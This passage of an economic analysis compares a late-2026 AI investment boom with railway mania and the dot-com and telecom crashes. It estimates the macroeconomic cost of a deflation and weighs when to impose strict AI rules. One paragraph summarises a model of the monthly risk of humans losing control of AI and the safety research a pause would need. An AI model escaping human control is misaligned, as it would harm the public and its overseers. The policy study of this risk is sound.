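Railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Campbell cites estimates that construction spending equalled 5.7 percent of Britain's GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848. Odlyzko puts spending in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles of line in 1846, after shares had begun to fall. It held long hearings on each scheme, but mainly to protect landowners, so its approval was a poor guide to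 whether a line would make money.

Britain's financial panic of 1847 did little to slow railway building, and railway spending was still enormous the next year. After the harvest failed in 1846, Britain paid for imported food with gold from the Bank of England. A law about money, not railways, then made the crisis worse. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank to back new banknotes with gold or government debt, so it had to restrict lending just when other banks needed help. The panic eased in October 1847 after the government let the Bank ignore the law.

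Railway companies had already spent so much that they kept building, since an unfinished line earned nothing and finishing it would bring at least a small return. As late as 1850, when shareholders were in despair, railway investment was higher than in any year before 1845. The rise in AI capital spending in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the boom has survived the fall in share prices. Railway spending rose for about two years after shares peaked, and only two months have passed since the share-price records of October.

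### Were railway shares too expensive?

Campbell doubts that railway shares were overpriced, even at the peak. To match the yield on other shares, the new railways needed to pay yearly dividends of about 5.3 percent of their construction costs. Established railways were paying up to 7.2 percent, and the new companies promised an average of 7.9 percent in their prospectuses, so an investor who believed those figures was not overpaying.

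Odlyzko argues that investors should not have believed the projections. The finished railway lines cost about 50 percent more than planned and brought in 30 to 40 percent less revenue, and running them took half of that revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. Together, these errors cut the annual return on a line's cost from the officially projected 7 percent to about 2.5 percent. Government bonds paid about 3 percent with far less risk.

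Both arguments can be right about the summer of 1845. Odlyzko shows that investors could have known by mid-1846 that the railways as a whole would disappoint them, but concedes that the case is weaker for mid-1845. By mid-1846 shares had been falling for months, so the more serious mistake was to keep approving and financing new lines.

Another possible explanation, from Pástor and Veronesi's model, is that share prices fall because a successful technology spreads its risk across the economy. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested that idea on British railway shares in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* and found little evidence for it.

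Investors had a good reason to ignore warnings in 1845, because an earlier railway boom had rewarded them for doing so. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the later one, as wildly speculative but profitable. To illustrate how these lines typically fared, Odlyzko describes an imaginary railway whose shareholders pay £20 in instalments for a share that falls to £10. The line runs far over budget and needs more money, but the share recovers after it opens and trades at £40 by 1845. A government that had stopped such lines when their share prices were lowest would have prevented good investments.

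### The internet and telecom collapse

According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, the Nasdaq rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then lost nearly 77 percent, or $4.4 trillion, by late September 2002. The boom included internet retailers that relied on money from shareholders and telecom companies that relied on loans.

In February 2000, for example, investors valued the online toy seller eToys at $7.7 billion, 257 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million. It was deliberately losing money to grow, so it could survive only as long as investors kept funding it. By November its shares had fallen from $86 to $6.25, and it closed the following March.

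Higher interest rates are the most common explanation for the timing of the dot-com crash. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75 to 6.5 percent. But the Nasdaq nearly doubled between the first increase and the March peak, so if higher rates caused the crash, they took a long time to do it. The Federal Reserve then cut its rate to 1.75 percent during 2001, but the Nasdaq fell for most of another year. The failed Microsoft settlement talks caused a steep one-day fall in April 2000, but companies like eToys would have run out of money anyway.

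Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Some equipment makers, such as Lucent, lent customers the money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now finances some of its buyers. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but executives at WorldCom said it was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. Engineers were also learning to send many colors of light through one strand of glass, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

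Most of the new fiber therefore sat unused. Carrying extra traffic on a finished cable costs almost nothing, so rivals with spare capacity kept cutting prices until they could not repay their loans. Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks all went bankrupt, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, which compares the two booms. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history until then, and the company had hidden billions of dollars of ordinary costs by recording them as capital spending. American telecom companies' actual capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

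### A law that helped to build the boom

Congress had encouraged some of this construction with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Until then, most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company. The act overrode state laws that protected these monopolies. It required the existing companies to connect newcomers' calls and lease them parts of their networks at regulated prices. It also let the largest local companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their markets to competitors.

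A newcomer could now reach customers without wiring a whole city. Hundreds of companies entered, and lenders could tell themselves that the law guaranteed each company a chance at a market worth many billions of dollars a year. They thought less about how all the newcomers were counting on the same customers. If ten companies each borrow enough to serve a fifth of a city, together they have paid for twice the capacity the city needs.

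The act was only partly to blame. Competition in long-distance service was legal well before 1996, and the long-distance networks had some of the largest surpluses of fiber. Still, the act illustrates Sinha's argument that permissive policy can inflate a boom better than AI policy does, because the act changed who was allowed to compete.

European governments also helped to weaken telecom companies by auctioning licenses for third-generation mobile networks at the height of the excitement. The companies had to pay for the licenses before they had any customers for the new service. Odlyzko ranks those auctions and American long-distance fiber as the two biggest investment disasters of the period, each costing on the order of 100 billion dollars or euros.

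### How often does a rule start the fall?

Nobody seems to have counted how many technology booms regulatory action has ended. The broad histories suggest that governments more often help start booms than end them.

In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner use "bubble" for any steep rise in prices followed by a steep fall, whether or not the prices were justified. They compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen (assets that are easy to trade), fuel (plenty of money and credit) and heat (speculators who buy because prices are rising). A new technology or a government policy provides the spark. In their account, the bubble ends when credit tightens, when the supply of new speculators runs out, or when bad news about future profits scares investors away. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2021), they apply this scheme to one episode after another and claim that it can help predict future bubbles.

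A strict AI rule would most likely act as bad news about profits, which could trigger the end of the boom. But Quinn and Turner give no figure for how often such news comes from a regulator.

Goldfarb and Kirsch come closer to the kind of list that a count would require. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including many that never produced a bubble, which avoids the mistake of looking only at famous crashes. They found that bubbles were more likely when four conditions came together:

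- nobody knew which companies would profit from the technology
- investors could buy shares in companies that depended on it
- a persuasive story made its success seem certain
- inexperienced investors were buying

These conditions explain why bubbles form but not what ends them. A researcher could record when governments regulated each of the 58 innovations and check whether prices fell more often afterward.

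Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest that patent lawsuits may have caused the fall in share price in one of their cases, the American Bell Telephone Company. Its shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. They recovered to between $200 and $230 after the Supreme Court upheld the company's rights. If the lawsuits did cause the fall, the shares suffered from legal uncertainty and gained when a clear decision ended it, though the decision also favored Bell.

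The condition about inexperienced investors fits the railways poorly. Campbell and Turner found that among the first subscribers to railway shares, women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided just 1.2 percent of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7 percent. Novices may have bought more heavily later, when the first owners sold, but experienced people clearly financed much of the disaster. The presence of insurers, pension funds and professional lenders in the AI boom is therefore little reassurance.

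### Triggers and weaknesses

Arguments about what caused a crash often confuse the trigger with the weakness. The trigger is the event that starts the selling, while the weakness is whatever turns the first losses into much larger ones, such as loans that borrowers cannot renew or capacity that nobody uses.

Debt magnifies owners' losses. In the earlier example, a late permit nearly wiped out a neocloud's owners, while a hyperscaler that had paid cash lost only 11 percent. A railway shareholder who had paid just the first tenth of a share's price could likewise lose all of that money if the line's value fell by 10 percent.

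Brunnermeier and Schnabel (2015) studied 23 bubbles over almost 400 years in *Bubbles and Central Banks* and found that the harm to the economy depended less on what people had bought than on how they had financed it. The worst crises followed lending booms in which investors had borrowed heavily and banks had also bought the assets. The dot-com boom was one of only two clear exceptions in a sample of mostly debt-financed bubbles, because shareholders rather than lenders had provided most of the money. The sample probably overrepresents severe cases because Brunnermeier and Schnabel started from a well-known history of financial crises, although they also looked for mild ones.

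The table separates the two for these booms and for two booms from the previous group of cases. The entries are judgments, and several of the triggers are uncertain.

| Boom | Likely trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | higher interest rates, with the blight and the November deadline | £142 million of unpaid instalments; lines that would earn too little |
| Dot-com companies, 2000 | higher interest rates and doubts about profits | constant need for new money from shareholders |
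| Telecom, 2000–2002 | falling share prices and scarcer credit | heavy debt; unused fiber |
| US nuclear power, 1974 | weaker demand and expensive finance | long construction times, which regulation made longer |
| Chinese tutoring, 2021 | the ban on profit | dependence on one business |

Only the Chinese tutoring companies clearly fell because of a rule, and that rule would have ruined them even if they had no debt. In the other cases, removing the trigger would probably have delayed the collapse for a while. If the Bank of England had left interest rates alone in October 1845, investors would still have owed £142 million for railways whose returns were going to disappoint them.

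A rule could therefore set off a large crash even if the rule itself were not very costly. People could also blame it for losses that debt had made almost inevitable. In a boom with little debt, a rule might do only modest damage.

### How late 2026 compares

Several weaknesses of earlier booms are present again. Borrowing costs are rising, which hyperscalers can absorb more easily than neoclouds can. If a neocloud has borrowed 80 percent of the cost of its data centers, each extra percentage point of interest costs its owners 4 percent of their stake a year.

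Anthropic's computing contracts and Google's purchase commitments also resemble the railway shareholders' unpaid instalments, because both companies made these commitments while money was easy to raise and must pay even if it no longer is. Unlike most railway shareholders, both have large revenues or cash reserves to pay with.

The AI boom differs most from the earlier ones in how quickly its equipment wears out. Railway lines and fiber last for decades. A surplus could therefore depress prices for years, but owners could also wait for demand to catch up. In Odlyzko's hypothetical railway, the shares took about four years to climb from £10 to £40, by which time a server that lasts six years would have only two left.

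This is bad for owners but could shorten a slump. If companies stopped buying servers, and the existing ones were evenly spread in age, a sixth would wear out each year, so a one-third surplus would be gone in two years even if demand did not grow. It would take longer in practice, because companies have bought so many servers recently that most are still fairly new.

AI investment is also a smaller share of the economy than railway investment was. At $600 to $800 billion, it is roughly 2 to 2.5 percent of American GDP, about a third of the share of British GDP that went into railways in 1847.

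Customers are already using what this boom has built, which is the best evidence that it will end differently. Telecom companies laid fiber for traffic that did not exist, while Microsoft and others cannot supply all the computing that customers want to buy. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about 19 times its annualized revenue, compared with 257 times for eToys. The hyperscalers also have very profitable older businesses, so they could survive a bad investment that would bankrupt a company with nothing else to sell.

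Railway shares, however, lost about two-thirds of their value even though the railways had real revenue. Established lines were paying good dividends in 1845, and traffic kept growing after the crash, but the new lines cost more and earned less than the old ones had led investors to expect. AI investors face the same risk, because the data centers now under construction will need additional customers. OpenAI's revenue was recently flat for two months, which is a reason to doubt that those customers will arrive on schedule, though two months is too short a period to show that demand has stopped growing.

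## What a deflation would cost the wider economy

A lasting fall in AI shares and spending would also hurt people who have never owned AI shares. Companies would build fewer data centers, so construction workers and equipment makers would lose business. Households whose shares had fallen would spend less. Lenders that had lost money on AI would have less to lend to everyone else. The drop in construction and household spending is fairly easy to estimate and would probably slow American growth rather than end it. Losses at lenders are harder to predict and could do much more damage.

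### AI's share of American growth

The Federal Reserve described AI investment as an important driver of American growth this year in its November report on financial stability, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Economists disagree widely about how important it is. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution for the whole of 2025 at roughly zero.

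Imports explain much of the gap. Economists measure a country's output, or GDP, by adding up spending and then correcting for trade:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, I and M both rise by $100,000 and American GDP does not change. If an economist counts the investment but does not subtract the import, Taiwan's output is counted as American. Furman does not subtract imports from his figure, which also covers all computing equipment and software, including purchases that have little to do with AI.

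Data center spending adds much less to American growth once imports are subtracted, as a rough calculation for 2026 shows. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion this year, up from roughly $400 billion last year. The $330 billion increase is about 1 percent of American output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. But Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, estimate that chips and servers make up 60 percent of a data center's capital cost, and that the United States imports well over 95 percent of its servers. Subtracting those imports leaves a contribution to growth of about 0.4 percentage points, and imports of some building materials reduce it further.

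Neither figure is precise, because the four companies' totals include foreign data centers and leave out other companies that build them. Subtracting the full price of a server also removes too much, because that price includes Nvidia's profit and the pay of its American engineers.

AI investment adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If the four companies spent the same $730 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to growth that year.

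### Two illustrations

If AI shares lost $3 trillion in value and did not recover, household spending would fall by $60 to $90 billion a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent of American output. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that households cut their yearly spending by 2 to 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. The loss of output would be a little smaller, since foreigners own some of the shares and households buy some imported goods. It would also build up slowly, because people wait to see whether prices recover. For example, Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion in one week of November, but prices partly rebounded within days.

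Suppose companies cut spending on AI data centers by $200 billion. The table breaks down that cut using Bernstein and Bloom's estimates, including their finding that labor is just under half the cost of constructing the building and its power and cooling systems.

| What companies stop buying | Amount | American output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips and servers | $114 billion | little |
| American chips and servers | $6 billion | $6 billion |
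| Construction labor | just under $40 billion | just under $40 billion |
| Building materials, power and cooling equipment | just over $40 billion | depends on how much is imported |
| Total | $200 billion | $45–86 billion |

Bernstein and Bloom report that even cooling equipment labeled "Made in USA" typically has 30 to 60 percent imported content. If half of all the materials and equipment came from abroad, the United States would lose about $65 billion of output, which is a third of the original cut and 0.2 percent of American GDP. Much of the remaining loss would fall on Taiwan, which sends the United States roughly $86 billion of assembled computing equipment a year and has a far smaller economy to absorb the loss.

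Together, the losses in the two illustrations come to $125 to $155 billion, or 0.4 to 0.5 percent of output. That is about a quarter of the American economy's usual yearly growth of about 2 percent. In a worse case, in which shares lose $10 trillion and companies halve a yearly building program of $700 billion, the loss would be 1.0 to 1.3 percent of output. Even this would not cause a recession by itself, although workers who lost their jobs would also spend less, which would reduce output further.

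The dot-com crash suggests these sums are about the right size. The Nasdaq's losses were equivalent to around $13 trillion in today's larger economy, and telecom spending also collapsed. The recession that followed in 2001 was mild and lasted eight months, but the Federal Reserve softened it by cutting interest rates deeply, whereas it now seems likely to raise them.

### Losses at lenders

Lenders can spread a loss much further than households do, because they work mostly with other people's money. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans backed by $10 of its own money, and must keep that ratio. If borrowers fail to repay $2, the bank has $8 of its own money left, which can support only $80 of loans. Unless it raises new money, it must cut its remaining $98 of loans by $18. By comparison, a household that loses $2 on shares cuts its yearly spending by 4 to 6 cents.

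AI companies sold about 31 percent of the bonds issued this year by non-financial American companies with good credit, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. Their publicly traded debt exceeds $1.1 trillion, and private lenders hold an unknown amount more. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

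It is hard to tell who would bear the losses. Michael Barr of the Fed said AI companies have more than $3 trillion of obligations, such as leases and guarantees, that do not appear on their balance sheets, and that these have grown faster than their recorded debt (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). The Fed thinks these obligations could protect the financial system, according to 信報, because a rich hyperscaler would absorb a loss that might otherwise fall on a lender. They also mean that hyperscalers could lose far more than their published debts suggest.

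The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is more worried about circular deals. Its October stability report, summarized in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), covers 14 such deals since 2023. In these deals, AI companies received about $300 billion in exchange for shares and $650 billion in debt, and promised their backers $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of these companies got into trouble, its backers could lose expected sales, the value of their shares and part of their loans all at once.

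According to 耿 and 刘 (2026) in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF thinks a fall in AI shares would threaten the financial system if existing weaknesses amplified it, but would not necessarily do so otherwise. In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The scenario models a general economic downturn, so it does not show what an AI crash alone would do to banks. The same week, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.1 percent, so it did not expect the danger to materialize this year.

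The Bank of England described in July how a fall in AI shares could feed on itself. Many investors have borrowed to buy shares in the same few companies and follow the same trend, so falling prices could force them to sell at the same time. In November, hedge funds (lightly regulated funds that often borrow to invest) made falls in these shares worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank found limited damage to other markets. It warned that in a more severe shock investors might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs.

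Government debt is also exposed, because investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make public debts easier to carry. The Bank of England noted in July that a change in those expectations could hurt government bonds. A halt to AI development could therefore raise the interest rates governments pay, even if few AI companies defaulted. The illustrations above do not include this possibility.

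Other institutions have issued similar warnings. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) compared the boom to past manias for canals, railways and the internet, according to *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026). These institutions are mostly concerned about disappointing profits, not strict laws. The Bank of England comes closest to discussing regulation when it lists uncertainty about the pace of data center development among the causes of recent price swings.

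In the Fed's autumn survey of people who follow financial markets, 87 percent named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). This widely reported figure overstates how many experts fear a crash, because the worries about AI included cyberattacks as well as share prices and complicated loans. A smaller share, 52 percent, named a broad fall in risky assets. The Fed collected the answers in September and October, before the November sell-off.

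### Gensler's forecast and the case against it

Gary Gensler goes further than the central banks and predicts a recession. "The only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic," Gensler said in November, and added that it would probably begin before the 2028 presidential election (Wilkins 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). He bases this on past booms, such as electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, when investors paid for a new technology's infrastructure years before the revenue arrived, then lost patience and cut back. The investor Ray Dalio and the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff have similar concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026).

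Gensler's forecast is less bold than it sounds, because the United States has had 12 recessions since the Second World War, and the chance of one starting in any given two years has been a little over one in four. If a recession began in 2027, AI might not be the cause, since energy prices and interest rates are also high. The historical pattern is also a poor guide to how severe a recession would be. The 1920s boom ended in the Great Depression, while the internet boom ended in a mild recession, and the main difference was how much damage the banking system suffered.

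There are good reasons to expect a milder outcome. In February the Fed's staff economists were not very concerned about technology companies' debts and worried more about share prices (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). Borrowing has grown a great deal since then, but the Fed judged in November that banks were sound, with capital near record highs, and that household debt was low compared with the size of the economy. If the hyperscalers' shareholders bear most of the losses, spending should drop by only a few cents for each dollar lost.

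The argument about imports also supports this view. If Hatzius is right that AI investment has added little to American output, then losing it would subtract little. But a crash could not be harmless if AI were responsible for nearly all recent growth, as some people claim.

A mild recession or a marked slowdown is therefore more likely than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, but the economy is more vulnerable than it was in 2001. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, described the world economy in November as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg." Governments have higher debts, and inflation limits how far central banks can cut interest rates. Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that policymakers have much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock. Hedge funds' borrowing is also at its highest since the Fed began collecting the figures in 2013.

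### A sudden stop or a gradual slowdown

The speed of a decline matters as well as its size. Suppose companies halve AI building from $700 billion a year to $350 billion. If a third of the cut comes out of American output, as in the earlier illustration, output falls by about $115 billion, or 0.36 percent. Spread over four years, the same cut takes less than 0.1 percentage points off growth each year. Electricians would have time to find other projects, and borrowers could finish half-built data centers and begin collecting rent. The Fed could also respond while the decline was still small.

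Investors would revalue AI companies as soon as they believed a strict rule would take effect, so most of the fall in share prices would come at the start, even if the government phased the rule in over four years. The fall would be smaller than under an immediate ban, because the companies would earn more before the rule took full effect. Lenders also look ahead, so the weakest borrowers, such as a neocloud that needs a new loan every few months, could lose access to credit on the day of the announcement.

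A gradual slowdown is safer for workers and lenders than a sudden stop, but it could waste more money if the boom is a bubble. If companies are building too many data centers, each extra year of construction adds to the eventual loss, as it did for British railways after 1845.

### What the losses might buy

Fewer data centers would leave more electricity, money and equipment for everyone else. Cheaper power is the easiest of these gains to measure, though economists would still have to estimate what customers would have paid if more data centers had opened. American customers pay more than $500 billion a year for electricity, so prices 2 percent lower than they would otherwise have been would save them at least $10 billion a year. Some of that saving would be lost income for power companies. And where the grid has spare capacity, a data center can lower other customers' bills by sharing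 the fixed costs.

Shorter waits for electrical equipment would also help manufacturers and housing developers, who need some of the same large transformers and switchgear as data centers. Bernstein and Bloom report that delivery times for this equipment are stretching to four years. The cost of these delays is harder to observe than their length.

The benefit of freeing capital for other uses is harder to estimate. In July the Bank of England saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to raise money. By November it thought their demand for capital might be pushing up interest rates around the world. If that is right, a slowdown in AI investment would make mortgages and business loans cheaper. But economists can't easily separate AI's effect on interest rates from the effects of inflation and government borrowing.

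Whether the country gained would depend on what the money earned elsewhere. Suppose investors move $200 billion from data centers to other projects that earn 7 percent a year. If the data centers would have earned only 2 percent, the country gains $10 billion a year. If they would have earned 15 percent, it loses $16 billion a year. A panic might prevent any gain, because frightened lenders would hold on to the money instead of lending it.

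A long halt could do the most economic damage by slowing growth in productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work. If going without better AI reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, output would end up about 1 percent lower. That is $320 billion a year in an economy of today's size, more than twice the combined loss in the two illustrations. The Bank of England thinks AI could raise productivity but considers the size and timing of the gains uncertain. A rule that only slowed construction in a few states would put much less of this growth at risk than a national cap on training.

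Preventing harm from AI could be worth more than all of these sums, but its value is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count some harms, such as cyberattacks, and estimate what they cost. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 percent of cases this year, attackers exploited a software flaw almost before its maker had time to fix it, over twice the share in 2021. It is much harder to show how many of these attacks a particular AI rule would have prevented.

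For a rare disaster, analysts can at best calculate how much a rule would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. Suppose a disaster would destroy a tenth of a year's American output, or $3.2 trillion. A rule that caused one year of the combined losses in the two illustrations would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 4 to 5 percentage points. If the disaster would destroy a whole year's output, about half a point would be enough. These calculations count only money, and no dollar figure makes sense for human extinction. Whether people think a rule against that risk is justified depends almost entirely on how likely they think extinction is and how much they think the rule would help.

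Preventing a serious accident could also protect the boom, as the earlier valuation example showed. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed a loss of public trust among the ways AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

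## When to regulate: before, during or after the boom

Governments that want strict AI rules must also choose when to impose them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but knows little about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The AI boom adds a financial side to the dilemma, because investors commit more money every month without knowing which rules will apply.

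### The case for acting early

Lenders and borrowers take fewer dangerous risks if they know about a rule in advance. Suppose a data center costs 85 to build and is worth 100 without a rule and 90 with one, so it is worth building either way. A lender will lend a neocloud 80 percent of the center's value. If the government passes the rule after the loan, the neocloud owes 80 on a center worth 90, and its owners' stake falls from 20 to 10. If the government passes the rule before the loan, the lender offers only 72, and the owners have a stake of 18. The rule lowers the center's value by 10 in both cases, but the neocloud is much more likely to survive more bad news if it has borrowed less.

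Political resistance to regulation may also grow with the boom. A rule that lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cost their shareholders $1 trillion if the companies were worth $10 trillion, and $2.5 trillion if they were worth $25 trillion. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small, well-organized groups usually defeat the general public in such contests. So far, though, opposition to data centers has grown along with the industry's wealth. More than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers in their communities, according to Bernstein and Bloom, and voters backed limits in almost every local ballot measure in November.

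Another reason to act early is that some harms may be impossible to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it could not switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. An industry should switch when:

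αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g₁)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. δ is the damage from each unit of the new technology, ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the rates at which the old and new technologies improve.

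In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. The formula implies that only about 3 percent of industries should have switched after 20 years, and 29 percent after 30. By year 30, the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to about 5 percent.

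Adoption should be even slower if the new technology improves faster. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and society loses relatively little by adopting it later if its benefits will keep growing quickly.

The 40-year figure is an illustration, not a recommendation for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, they would learn little during a long delay.

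Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and recommend a cap on how much a developer can scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer has learned privately. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and can measure how far the technology has scaled, and real regulators may fall short on both. The waiting period in Amodei's plan is similar to this cap. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls it a speed limit on AI building the next AI and reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

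Delay can also make good laws harder to write. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw on the idea of technical debt, in which shortcuts in software make later changes harder. They argue that Congress has built up a similar debt by relying on laws written for other industries. AI now depends on data brokers, cloud companies and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. Their argument also counts against haste, since a hurried AI law would be another shortcut.

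### The case for waiting

A government that acts early may regulate the wrong thing and lose ground to a rival while it corrects the mistake. Adam Thierer makes this case in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He expects New York's one-year pause on data centers to deprive the state of jobs, investment and tax revenue, and to set America back in its competition with China. He sees Europe as a warning. The European Commission has said that Europe depends heavily on foreign suppliers for core digital technologies, and Thierer blames overregulation for that dependence.

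The warning about lost investment is plausible for New York, because builders can easily move to another state. But they are much more likely to go to Ohio than to China, so one state's pause does little to help a foreign rival. Overregulation also only partly explains Europe's dependence. The studies found that Europe's privacy law reduced American venture investment there by about $1.6 billion a year, far too little to explain why Europe has no hyperscalers. Thierer also compares data centers to American nuclear power, but reactor orders collapsed largely because demand weakened and money became scarce.

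The fear of China is a better argument against a national cap on training. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses it to limit how long a pause could last. Gan relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, so a developer that can delay by a year has 30 months in total.

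By the end of that period, without new safety research, the monthly risk of losing control of AI would be about 57 times a proposed limit of roughly 1 percent. Researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times to meet the limit. Gan estimates that this would take about 17 months if a developer used all its computing power for safety research. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the limit would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

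One policy that can meet both is to do only safety research at first and then develop new models at the original pace. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. A developer that starts a year late therefore needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep that pace, and can use many of the others for safety. In Gan's scenario, such a policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

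Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan's model also leaves out the rival's decisions, so the rival can't speed up when the leader pauses. Still, the scenario shows that competition with China could justify limiting the length of a pause without ruling one out. It also suggests that waiting is risky, because a later pause would have to be shorter if China narrows the American lead during the boom.

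### What waiting does to the expected loss

Some people would wait to regulate because they expect AI shares to crash anyway, leaving less value for a strict rule to destroy. Suppose AI companies are worth $10 trillion now and will be worth either $25 trillion or, after a crash, $5 trillion in two years. Suppose also that a strict rule would lower their value by 10 percent.

| When the government acts | Value of AI companies | Loss from the rule |
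|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| In two years, if the boom continues | $25 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| In two years, after a crash | $5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

If p is the chance of a crash, the expected loss from waiting, in trillions of dollars, is:

2.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 2.5 − 2p

This is less than $1 trillion only if p exceeds 75 percent. Even pessimists rarely claim that much certainty. Gensler expects "some breakage" within 18 to 30 months, according to Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*, but that could mean share prices fall by much less than half.

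A loss two years away also counts for less than a loss today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting reduces the expected loss if the chance of a crash is above about 65 percent. At that probability, $10 trillion is a fair price for the companies now, because their expected value in two years is $12.1 trillion, a return of 10 percent a year. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss only if AI shares are overpriced today, so a government that delays a rule to save shareholders money is assuming that the market price is too high.

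The table also understates the cost of early action, because a rule passed now would still be in force in two years. If the boom continued until then, the rule would leave AI companies worth $22.5 trillion instead of $25 trillion, the same $2.5 trillion loss as if the government had waited. Timing mainly changes who loses money and how much they have borrowed by then. Investors who bought at high prices just before a late rule would lose the most.

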